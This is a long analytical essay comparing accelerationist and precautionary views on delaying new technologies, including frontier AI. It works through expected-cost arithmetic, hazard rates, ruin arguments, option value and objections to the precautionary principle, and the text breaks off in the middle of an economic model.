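# When delaying a technology is costly and when a technology is a genuine exception: accelerationist and precautionary views

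## What the dispute is about

Accelerationists and defenders of precaution disagree about when a society should hold back a new technology. Accelerationists point out that most new technologies have left people better off, so delay usually deprives people of some benefit. Defenders of precaution point out that some technologies did serious damage before anyone could prove the danger. People had this argument about pesticides, nuclear power and genetically modified crops long before they had it about artificial intelligence (AI).

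Much of the present argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some developers hope to build superintelligence, AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Much of the fear about superintelligence is that alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, will fail.

### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who can delay a technology, whether a regulator, a government or the company that makes it, has to decide before all the evidence is in. They may restrain a technology that turns out to be safe, which is a false alarm, or fail to restrain one that turns out to be harmful, which is a missed warning. Asbestos is a standard example of a missed warning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that by the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it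 was often too late to prevent severe damage. Saccharin, the artificial sweetener, is a false alarm by the test in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which requires that regulators acted against a suspected risk and that later evidence shows with high confidence that the risk was not there.

The cost of delay is the benefits, including lives, that people forgo because a useful technology arrives later than it could have. Investigators can often count the people made ill or injured after a missed warning, but a patient who dies two years before a delayed drug reaches the market seldom appears in any figures. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complains in *Precaution (Of A Sort) Without Principle* that the maxim "better safe than sorry" is based on the assumption that delay causes no such losses. This complaint does not depend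 on the institute's politics.

By April 2021, monitoring in Britain had found a possible link between the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine and a rare kind of blood clot that was more common in younger people. *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021), from the Winton Centre in Cambridge, compares the benefits and harms of using the vaccine. It estimates that among 100,000 people aged 20 to 29, with the virus as rare as it was that March, the vaccine would prevent 0.8 intensive-care admissions over sixteen weeks and cause 1.1 serious harms.

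Suppose an equally effective vaccine without the clot risk is sixteen weeks away. Waiting for it would lead to 0.8 more admissions but prevent 1.1 serious harms, so waiting is slightly better. If the early reports had overstated the danger and waiting would prevent only 0.5 serious harms, it would be the worse choice, because it would still lead to 0.8 more admissions.

The choice also depends on the length of the wait and the person's age. The clot risk comes once, at the injection, while the vaccine prevents about 0.05 admissions each week. If the safer vaccine were more than 22 weeks away, vaccinating at once would be better even on the higher estimate of harm. For people in their sixties, the figures were 14.1 admissions prevented against 0.2 harms, so no likely error in the clot data would justify waiting. The Winton Centre also warned that its comparison left out long COVID and the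 spread of infection to others, both of which favour vaccinating.

The same reasoning works for any technology. Let *p* be the probability that it is harmful, *M* the cost of a missed warning and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Restraint has the lower expected cost when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

If a technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, delay is right whenever going ahead with a dangerous technology would do more than nine times as much harm as delaying a safe one. A technology that is 90 percent likely to be safe can therefore still warrant delay, so "it will probably be fine" is not by itself a reason to go ahead.

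Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, develops a fuller version of this rule from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a real signal from noise. The best policy is a red light when false alarms do little harm relative to missed warnings, a green light when they do a lot, and an amber light in between. Amber means that the regulator should wait and monitor, for instance by allowing a trial of limited size and length. This middle zone exists only because research can partly distinguish harmful technologies from safe ones. If the public trusts no research, the zone disappears and each interest group chooses red or green based on its own guess about the consequences of each error, which Kaivanto expects to lead to polarisation. Kaivanto also doubts that limited trials suit general-purpose AI models, because they have so many possible uses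 that nobody can credibly list the consequences of a mistake.

### What "delay" can mean

People use "delay" for slowing invention, slowing approval and slowing adoption, and the costs and benefits of these differ a good deal.

Slowing invention means that researchers learn later how to make a technology. A funding cut or a ban on a line of research can do this, such as the global ban on advanced AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose. Slowing approval means that the technology exists but nobody may sell or release it until it passes a regulator's review or the maker's own safety review. Slowing adoption means that hospitals, firms and households take up a permitted technology late because of rules on its use, expense or distrust.

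The harm from slow approval is the easiest to estimate, since the product exists and trials have usually measured what it does. The harm from slow invention is the hardest to see, and it includes delays to later inventions that would have built on the missing discovery. Slow adoption is often easy to reverse, and a country can hold back one use while it watches how another goes. But limits on approval and adoption do not protect against dangers that arise in the laboratory, such as the escape of an engineered virus or an AI system that does damage during testing.

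A person can favour speed at one stage and restraint at another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concludes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, under many assumptions, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise treats precaution as a way to manage how an innovation enters use, through experiments and gradual scaling-up, rather than as a reason to ban it.

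### Presumption and the burden of proof

When evidence is thin, the outcome of a dispute often depends on who has to supply it. In *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, Godden and Walton (2007) define a presumption as a status that a claim can have in an argument, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who would reject the claim. That person must offer good enough reasons or concede. The presumption of innocence is a familiar example. Godden and Walton think that defeating a presumption should normally take less than conclusive proof of the opposite.

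The presumption for progress is the default belief that a new technology will do more good than harm, so anyone who wants to delay it must give reasons. An exception is a technology that should not get this presumption because of its specific features.

Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop who wrote on rhetoric, described two presumptions that conflict in disputes over new technology. The first is against every change, so the reformer must make the case for it. The second is against every restriction, because Whately held that a restriction is "in itself an evil" and its defenders must show that it is necessary. A new technology is a change and a ban on it is a restriction, so each side can claim a presumption in its favour.

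A presumption stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it, and Whately also insisted that it is not a judgment of probability. Someone may accept that most technologies have turned out well, a claim about frequency that historians can check, and still reject the procedural rule that critics must prove the harm first. As the arithmetic above shows, a low probability of harm does not settle the matter when one mistake is far worse than the other.

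Advocates on both sides have written the burden of proof into their principles. In *The Proactionary Principle*, the philosopher Max More places it on those who propose restrictive measures. The policy writer Adam Thierer would permit experiments unless there is a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm. The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which serious possible harm can justify restraint before anyone has proved it. Weaker versions do not mention the burden of proof, while stronger ones place it on the technology's proponent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics often misread the stronger versions as a demand for certainty, when they usually require the proponent to show safety to some set standard. The misreading is partly understandable, since Kaivanto quotes one extreme version that forbids an activity until science shows that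 the damage will not occur.

The burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a product's safety. Makers have a reason to test a product if they must show that it is safe, but they may prefer not to test it if it counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

### Adding up risk over time

The vaccine's clot risk came all at once, but many other dangers are present every year, and comparing a long wait with a short one requires a way to add them up. Engineers use the hazard rate. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards agency NIST, defines this as the rate at which the units still working at a given moment are failing, and compares it to a speedometer reading. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) applies the idea to civilisation. Its hazard rate is the risk of an existential catastrophe in a given period, provided none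 has happened before.

Adding the hazards of all the years gives the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability that the catastrophe happens at some point in those years is

1 − e^(−*H*),

where e is about 2.718. With a hazard of 1 percent a year for 50 years, *H* is 0.5 and the probability is about 39 percent. Simply adding the percentages would give 50, which is too high, because the hazard in year 40 applies only to a world that has survived the first 39 years.

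| Hazard per year | Years | Cumulative hazard *H* | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 2% | 25 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 86% |

Doubling the hazard while halving the time exposed to it leaves the total unchanged, so a faster and more dangerous route need not be riskier overall. A constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain eventually, but a falling hazard may not. If the hazard is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total hazard *H* never exceeds 0.02, and the chance of catastrophe ever occurring stays just under 2 percent. Actual yearly rates are uncertain, however, because there is no record of past existential catastrophes from which to estimate them.

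### Whose lives count

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *AI acceleration*, from the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, describes the philosopher Toby Ord's example of such a loss, a "world in chains" in which a global totalitarian regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance permanently impossible.

The weight such an event should get depends partly on ethics. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, from an impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might ever live. If a ten-year delay to superintelligence lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an average of 80 million of the roughly eight billion people alive. But about 170,000 people die every day, or 620 million in ten years. If superintelligence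 would have prevented even a fifth of those deaths, the delay would lose more existing lives than it saved. On the impersonal view, extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, so the deaths caused by the delay look small compared with the benefit of lowering the risk.

The person-affecting view does not always favour speed, though. If the same delay cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, it would save 800 million existing people on average, more than all the deaths in the decade. Thinkers also do not always keep to one view. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic, given how much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the far future.

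### Four positions

Some people think new technology, including AI, should arrive as fast as possible, because they believe progress saves lives and regulators tend to obstruct it. Others think that whenever a technology might do serious harm, restraint can be right even before the harm is proven. A third group keeps the presumption in favor of progress for nearly every technology but drops it for a few, including frontier AI. A fourth group accepts that some technologies might deserve special restraint but finds the case for including AI too weak.

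Many people who want to slow AI favour speed in other technologies. In *The "technology" bucket error* (2023), Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, says that technological progress as a whole has done more good than harm. She objects to treating "technology" as one kind of thing and predicting the next case from its average record. Matthew Yglesias, in the newsletter Slow Boring, blames the activists of the 1970s for regulation that made nuclear power uneconomic, but still regards an attempt to build superintelligence as plainly risky. He was replying to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a well-known statement of the case for speed in general by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and gave rising productivity among makers of illicit fentanyl as one counterexample. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban with no end date, seem to favour building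 superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

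## The case for moving fast

The general case for speed combines five claims: technology has made people far healthier and richer, most of the benefit goes to users rather than inventors, growth compounds, the victims of delay go unnoticed, and societies learn to make a technology safe mainly by using it. People who accept all five still disagree about what would justify an exception.

### What technology has done so far

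In 1800, about 43 percent of newborns died before their fifth birthday (Our World in Data, *The short history of global living conditions*, 2016). By 2024 the share was 3.7 percent (WHO, *Child mortality (under 5 years)*, 2026). That was still 4.9 million deaths in a year, but at the 1800 rate the same number of births would have meant roughly 56 million deaths. Average life expectancy worldwide rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023 (Our World in Data, *Life expectancy*).

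The World Bank economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler (2026) estimates in *Extreme Poverty* that around 60 percent of people lived on less than $3 a day in 1950 and about 10 percent do now, though the early figures are uncertain because few countries ran surveys. That tenth is about 826 million people, according to the United Nations' *No poverty*. Progress on both extreme poverty and child mortality has slowed. Child mortality has fallen less than half as fast since 2015 as in the previous fifteen years, and Mahler expects extreme poverty to rise to about 15 percent by 2050 if countries stay on their current paths.

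It is harder to say how much of this is due to technology. Jamison, Murphy and Sandbu (2016), in *Why has under-5 mortality decreased at such different rates in different countries?*, studied 95 low- and middle-income countries, where average child mortality fell from 143 to 62 per thousand between 1970 and 2000. They attributed 3 percent of the fall to higher incomes, 8 percent to women's schooling, 9 percent to more physicians and the remaining 80 percent to "technical progress", which is the share their other variables could not explain. That share includes better public health services and the speed at which a country adopts methods already used elsewhere, so it measures more than invention.

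Bishai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Factors Contributing to Maternal and Child Mortality Reductions*, examined whether fewer children died between 1990 and 2010 because more families had things like clean water, schooling and vaccines, or because each of these had become more effective. On average across 768 versions of their model, wider coverage accounted for 89 percent of the improvement. This seems to be the opposite of what Jamison and colleagues found, but the two teams classify the same events differently. When a vaccine reaches more villages, Bishai and colleagues count that as coverage, while Jamison and colleagues leave much of it in technical progress.

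*Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, a modelling study of the global immunisation programme that began in 1974, estimates that vaccines have prevented 154 million deaths and account for 40 percent of the fall in infant mortality. These gains required people to invent the vaccines and governments to pay for delivering them.

*The Determinants of Mortality*, by Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, "tentatively" identifies the application of science and technology as the ultimate cause of improvements in overall health, and plays down the direct effect of income. I think the best evidence is a comparison by Jamison and colleagues. Many middle-income countries now have life expectancies above 75 with incomes close to those of the United States around 1900, when Americans could expect to live about 49 years, so income alone cannot explain the difference. Technology has contributed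 less directly to the fall in extreme poverty. Mahler names bursts of economic growth as a major driver, and most of the countries still stuck in poverty suffer from conflict, corruption or poor economic management, which new inventions may do little to fix.

### Who gets the benefit

The economist William Nordhaus concluded in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) that inventors keep only a minuscule fraction of the value of their inventions. If so, most of the loss from delaying an invention falls on other people.

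*Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, explains an earlier version of the calculation. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep its price up and take the gain as profit, or competition can force the price down and pass the gain to buyers. To measure the innovators' share, Nordhaus looked for profits beyond the normal return on investment and risk. He estimated that innovators in American business outside farming since the Second World War capture about 7 percent of the benefit in the first year, and that their extra profits shrink by 20 percent a year as patents expire and rivals copy or improve on the product. After ten years the innovator gets less than 1 percent of that year's benefit, while buyers still enjoy the lower price. Over the whole life of an innovation, the innovator's share is about 2.2 percent.

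Nordhaus's figure is an average, and drug companies with strong patents may keep much more of the benefit. It also measures only how the benefit is divided and does not subtract harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. A firm that receives a fiftieth of the benefit may bear only a small part of any damage, unless the law makes it pay. So the result is a reason to worry about delay, but it does not show that firms will be careful enough without regulation.

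### How growth compounds

Suppose average income is $50,000. After 50 years of 2 percent growth it will be about $135,000, and after 50 years of 3 percent growth about $219,000. The ratio is

(1.03 / 1.02)^50 ≈ 1.63,

so one extra percentage point a year leaves people about 63 percent richer. After a century they would be more than two and a half times as rich.

The economist Tyler Cowen builds an ethical argument on this arithmetic in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He thinks people in the distant future matter nearly as much as people now, and that societies should therefore aim for the highest growth they can sustain, so long as they respect basic human rights. His measure of wealth includes leisure and the environment as well as market income. Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok, has also promoted the idea that growth brings safety. Its post *Stagnation is the real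 risk* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that richer people value their lives more and so spend more on reducing danger.

Marc Andreessen argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that better technology is the only source of growth that can last. He sees only two other sources, more people and more natural resources, but populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited.

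Compounding is a strong argument against rules that slow innovation across the economy year after year, but a much weaker one against a single pause. If growth stopped for two years and then resumed at 3 percent, people would be about 6 percent poorer at each later date than they would otherwise have been. Delaying one technology would usually reduce incomes by less. The exception is a technology that would itself raise the growth rate, as Andreessen expects AI to do.

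### The victims nobody sees

Econlib (2007), an economics website, argues that blocking progress has an opportunity cost, and that the progress it prevents is as real a loss as visible damage. In The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly adds that keeping things as they are has its own penalties, which may only become visible much later.

Accelerationists think uneven blame makes regulators too cautious. An official who approves a dangerous drug may face injured patients, reporters and a public inquiry, but people seldom complain about the deaths caused by holding back a good one. Suppose allowing a harmful technology does 100 units of harm and restricting a safe one does 20. Under the expected-cost rule above, an official should restrict a technology when the chance that it is harmful is above about 17 percent. An official who counts only a quarter of the harm from restricting safe technologies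 will set that threshold at about 5 percent, and so will hold back many technologies that would make people better off.

I find this persuasive for drug approval, where one agency makes the decision and gets the blame, but less so as a general law. Some harms from new technologies are also slow to appear, as with asbestos, and a company with a product to sell will complain loudly about delay even if its future customers cannot. Judging the size of the bias requires looking at particular delays, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them in lives.

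### Learning by using

The AstraZeneca vaccine also illustrates the claim about safety. Among people in their twenties, it caused an estimated 1.1 serious harms per 100,000. A trial that vaccinated 20,000 people of that age would have an 80 percent chance of finding no cases. Doctors could detect a harm that rare only after very many people had received the vaccine.

Max More builds *The Proactionary Principle* around the idea that people learn by acting as well as by anticipating. He argues that a society that forbids experiments loses the knowledge they would have produced, and he would rather address side effects through compensation and repair than prohibition. Adam Thierer defends his own version of this view in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that if governments base policy on worst cases, the best cases will never happen, and that people can usually deal with problems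 as they arise.

Learning by use works only if early failures are small enough to survive and somebody notices them in time. It also takes deliberate effort. The Stanford Review quotes Jason Crawford, a pro-progress writer, as saying that safety is "an achievement", the product of good engineering and sound governance. On his view, a society that favours progress should want to speed up safety work too.

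### How far the advocates would go

Max More is less absolute than his reputation suggests. He would consider restricting an activity if its possible harm is both severe and reasonably likely, and he would give irreversible effects priority over temporary ones. He also wants officials to revisit each restriction after a set time. But he ranks known threats above hypothetical ones, which makes it hard to act on a danger that has never occurred. Thierer makes an exception for compelling cases of serious harm, and Cowen's requirement that growth be sustainable leaves room, in principle, to hold back something that threatens civilisation.

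Andreessen makes no such allowance. He describes a campaign against technology that has gone by names such as "existential risk", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He mentions car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire as causes of death that AI could address, but does not estimate how many people it would save or how soon.

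Fortune (2023) responded by asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and how to account for the lives that AI might end. The first question is fairly easy to answer, since a ban like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want would also delay any medical discovery that needs more capable general models. The second is a much better objection, because Andreessen counts the harm from heeding a false alarm but not the harm from ignoring a real one. "Murder" is also a poor description, because someone who delays AI for fear that it will kill people does not intend the deaths that follow. The claim that a death from delay matters as much as a death from haste still stands, and Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence includes both.

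Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022, and The Stanford Review describes it as a reaction against AI "doomers". Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. In their early posts, the founders went beyond human welfare, presenting the growth of intelligence and energy use as the continuation of a tendency in physics and professing no special loyalty to biological life. Andreessen puts Verdon's pseudonym first on his list of "patron saints", but his own argument is about people, and he insists that machines work for us and that humans will always be their masters. Someone who favours speed in order to save human lives has no reason to welcome a future in which machines replace humans. Even if the tendency in physics is real, it doesn't show that the result would be good.

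### From technology in general to one technology

Matthew Yglesias accepts that technology has been the main source of human betterment. But in Slow Boring he objects to inferring "this technology will be good" from "technology has been good overall", which he calls the Techno-Optimist's Fallacy. Learning to dry herbs and make matches was useful, but cigarettes did a great deal of harm. Ships that could cross oceans were a disaster for the indigenous peoples of the Americas. He adds that even good technologies are mostly usable only because of safeguards, such as not letting people flush nuclear waste down the toilet.

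This is logically right. An average is a reasonable starting guess about a new case when little else is known, and it should carry less weight as people learn more.

One reader of Slow Boring defended the accelerationist view by arguing that techno-optimists need not believe all progress is good, only that activists and bureaucrats are bad at deciding which progress to allow. Andreessen, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, similarly argues that the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers, and that central planners cannot gather it.

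This is a better argument than the one Yglesias attacks, but an example with invented numbers shows its limits. If 50 of 1,000 new technologies are harmful, and regulators stop 40 of those but also 95 safe ones, about 70 percent of their interventions are false alarms. The public is still better off with the regulators if missing a harmful technology does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as stopping a safe one. For most consumer products, the two errors may well do similar harm, in which case the accelerationist is right. With a technology that could kill millions of people, even regulators who make many mistakes could be worth having, provided they can recognise the danger at all.

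### Whether everyone shares the gains

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson raise a different objection in *Power and Progress* (2023). They accept that technology can make a society richer, but deny that most people automatically benefit. In the early decades of Britain's industrial revolution, output rose while workers' real wages barely moved. Wages caught up later, when new industries needed more labour and workers unionised and gained political power.

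Andreessen replies that technology raises productivity and that markets pay workers according to what they add, so wages go up. He says 300 years of history prove it. Acemoglu and Johnson answer by distinguishing average from marginal productivity. Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes 1,000 chairs a day. The owner installs machines, dismisses 90 workers and makes 1,200 chairs a day with the other ten. Output per worker rises from 10 chairs to 120, but if an eleventh worker would add almost nothing, the owner has no reason to hire one or to pay more.

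Accelerationists can also argue that buyers gain from cheaper chairs whatever happens to wages, and Nordhaus's figures support them. But his 98 percent is the share of the gains that goes to everyone except the innovator, and it doesn't show how much reaches the poor. Health gains have also been uneven. Child mortality has fallen enormously, yet in sub-Saharan Africa it is still nearly 14 times as high as in Europe and Northern America. According to the summary in NBER's *The Determinants of Mortality*, Cutler and colleagues predict that faster medical progress will probably widen health inequalities.

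The long-run figures support the accelerationists' claim that most people, including most of the world's poor, eventually gained. They do not show that this happens without help, or quickly enough for the workers who lose their jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson mainly want to change which technologies firms develop and who has a say in them, for instance by favouring tools that give workers new tasks over tools that replace them. Delaying a malaria vaccine would not further that aim.

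## The case for precaution

When a technology's first failures are small and fixable, people can learn about it by using it. Defenders of precaution worry mainly about harm that spreads before anyone notices it or that nobody can reverse. They disagree about how much evidence of such harm is needed to justify restraint, and how much restraint it justifies.

### Weaker and stronger versions

In June 1992, governments meeting in Brazil adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment should not put off cost-effective measures merely because scientists are not fully certain. GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, a commentary on the text, describes this as the first global codification of the precautionary approach. It is a weak version because it rules out only one reason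 for doing nothing, and a government can still reject a measure as too expensive.

The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) describes a January 1998 meeting of 32 people, including scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The threat need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement does not limit the response to cost-effective measures. It places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It also calls for an open process that includes the people affected and examines every alternative, including no action.

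Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, set a still higher standard of proof. They would forbid an action suspected of severe public harm until there is "scientific near-certainty about its safety". But they would apply this rule only where the harm could be global and total, so it covers far fewer activities than the Wingspread version. Because a principle can be strict about evidence but narrow in scope, "weak" and "strong" are rather crude labels. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects ranking precautionary principles on a single scale.

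The German philosopher Hans Jonas had argued for precaution before either conference, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought modern technology had become powerful enough to endanger humanity's existence, and that nobody has the right to gamble with that. He therefore proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives forecasts of harm priority over forecasts of benefit.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm object that people who keep discounting the evidence on one side will end up with false beliefs and may do more harm than good. One reply is that scientists should seek the truth while regulators try to avoid harm. A toxicologist can honestly report a 10 percent chance that a chemical is dangerous, and a regulator can decide that 10 percent is too high. This division of roles keeps most of what Jonas wanted without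 distorting the estimate.

### Ruin

Taleb and colleagues borrow the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance. A gambler who loses half his money can try to win it back, but one who loses all of it cannot return to the game. If each bet carries a 1 percent chance of ruin, the chance of ruin somewhere in 100 bets is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent.

If each bet carries a 1 percent chance of ruin, the chance of ruin after 500 bets is more than 99 percent. Each bet may look reasonable on its own, but the reasoning that justifies the first also justifies the next, so anyone who accepts such risks should judge the whole series. To keep the total chance of ruin from 100 technologies below 1 percent, a society could accept only about a 0.01 percent chance from each.

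The calculation assumes that the risk recurs and does not shrink. If people learn to make each bet safer, the total risk can stay low, as it does when the hazard rate halves every year. A 1 percent risk taken only once stays at 1 percent. That may be far too high when everyone's life is at stake, but Taleb and colleagues go further and say that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

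Taleb and colleagues support this with a second argument. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so permanent destruction counts as infinite harm. Any chance of it, however small, then outweighs every finite benefit. But delay may also carry some chance of extinction, for instance from a pandemic that the delayed technology would have stopped. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, and comparing them cannot settle which is better. They treat the risk from ordinary natural variation as practically zero, since life has survived trillions of such variations over three billion years, but engineered viruses and nuclear war have no such record. The argument from repeated bets is better because it does not rely on infinite losses.

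Taleb and colleagues reserve their principle for harm that can spread through a whole system and has "fat tails", meaning that one event can outweigh all the others combined. Wealth has fat tails because one person can own more than the poorest two billion, whereas body weight does not, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. When harm has fat tails, a long record without disaster is poor evidence of safety. They cite the financial crash of 2008, which came after two decades of apparent stability.

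By this test, Taleb and colleagues argue, the principle clearly applies to genetically modified crops. The plants can breed with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the two, and farmers grow the same crop over enormous areas. In 2014 modified varieties made up almost 90 percent of American corn and 94 percent of soybeans. Taleb and colleagues exempt small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from an accident stays local and researchers have studied the risks extensively, but they would invoke the principle against large-scale use.

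In their case against the crops, they give good reasons to think a modified gene could spread widely, but much less reason to think its spread could ruin the world's ecosystems or food supply. They believe analysts can identify a systemic risk without knowing what form the harm would take. By that standard, a great many things that people use worldwide would count as systemic risks. A more selective rule would also require a plausible way for wide use to cause permanent global loss.

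### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that irreversible harm can justify waiting even for someone who is not averse to risk. The argument requires only that people cannot undo the choice and might learn more later, so it also applies to harms short of catastrophe.

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. It has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, in which case the second period brings a permanent loss of 200 instead of a benefit. Everyone learns at the start of the second period whether it is harmful. If it is harmful, already in use and impossible to withdraw, the loss occurs.

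| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw | 20 | −190 | −1 |
| Wait, then deploy only if harmless | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Deploy now and withdraw before the harm | 20 | 10 | 19 |

Waiting beats deploying at once by 10 if the deployment is irreversible, but deploying at once beats waiting by 10 if people can withdraw the technology in time. The benefit, the loss and the probability of harm are the same in both cases, so the better choice depends on whether withdrawal would work, which is a disputed question of fact for AI.

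The example also shows how an ordinary cost-benefit study can go wrong. If the chance of harm is 7 percent, irreversible deployment has an expected value of 5.3, so it looks worthwhile in a study that compares it only with never deploying. But waiting has an expected value of 9.3. Deploying now is the best choice only if the chance of harm is below 5 percent. At 5 percent, the expected loss (200 × 5 percent) equals the 10 given up by waiting.

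Waiting also causes irreversible harm. A patient who dies in the first period gains nothing from a cure in the second, so the first-period benefit of 10 should include preventing such deaths. If including them raised that benefit to 25, deploying now would be worth 14 and waiting would still be worth 9. The argument therefore does not show that delay is generally better.

### Avoiding the worst case

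These calculations need a probability of harm, and for a new technology there may be no good estimate. One rule that doesn't need probabilities is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how badly this can work. One option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, depending on how things turn out. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

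The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) defends maximin only under four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have results they find unacceptable, and those results are realistic, not merely imaginable. His everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks climate change also meets the conditions, and that people who disagree about climate policy are really disagreeing about whether it does.

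For new technology, the condition about gains is probably the hardest to meet. Someone who thinks life is already good enough may care little about what superintelligence would add, but someone with a fatal disease may care a great deal and would not accept the present as a tolerable minimum. The condition about probabilities is also open to challenge. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends paying more attention to bad outcomes, without ignoring good ones, even when people know the probabilities precisely.

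Rules other than maximin could also count as precautionary. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that people might treat with iron acetate. The treatment might save the lake, be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or fail. The chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as a loss of 5, and the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12. The worst result of treatment is a loss of 17, while the worst result of doing nothing is a loss of 12, so doing nothing is the maximin choice.

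Minimax regret compares each result with the best that people could have achieved had they known the facts, and selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall. Treating the lake falls short by at most 5, if the treatment proves useless, while doing nothing can fall short by 7, if treatment would have worked, so the rule favors treatment. Because it counts missed benefits, it includes the losses from delay, which maximin largely leaves out. The principle "better safe than sorry" does not settle whether to use maximin or minimax regret.

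### Whether the principle forbids every option

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Precautions & nature* that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. They forbid regulation, inaction and every step in between, because each carries some risk. For example, a rule against any action that might cause serious harm would forbid doctors to give the AstraZeneca vaccine, because of the risk of clots, but would also forbid health officials to withhold it, because of the risk from the virus. Sunstein thinks people get guidance from the principle only by focusing on some risks and ignoring the rest.

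In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the wider version of this complaint the dilemma objection. According to the objection, weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution, and strong versions are self-contradictory.

Steel finds several common replies inadequate. Some defenders would ignore threats without enough evidence behind them, but there may also be enough evidence that a precaution causes harm. Others say that a precaution is always against a particular danger. Doctors give antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection, so on this view they can apply the principle without considering drug-resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a serious side effect just because it is not the danger people had in mind.

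Gardiner's restrictions avoid the contradiction. If delay could also lead to an unacceptable outcome, caution does not guarantee a tolerable minimum and his rule does not apply. Steel objects that the restrictions leave only easy cases, in which many other decision rules would lead to the same choice. They offer little help when the precaution is expensive or might fail. The criticism is fair, but Gardiner's conditions still identify what people must establish before appealing to the worst case.

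Steel's own solution is proportionality, the requirement that a precaution match the threat. He develops this into a test of consistency, under which the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also condemn it. A rule to restrain any activity that might cause serious harm fails this test, because it condemns both a dangerous drug and the delay of a useful one. A rule to restrain any activity with a scientifically plausible path to human extinction avoids this problem. Delaying a drug may lead to thousands of deaths, but it has no such path, so the rule can recommend restraint without also condemning the delay.

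This answers the charge of incoherence, but it does not guarantee that precaution wins. An accelerationist can reply that delaying AI also has a plausible path to extinction, if people will need advanced AI to prevent some other catastrophe. Both sides then need evidence for the paths they fear.

### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Societies can also adopt a technology gradually and change course as they learn. Economists have modelled this choice, and their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about where the learning comes from.

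Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that time alone reveals the danger. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the technology when

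gain now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × cost of being stuck.
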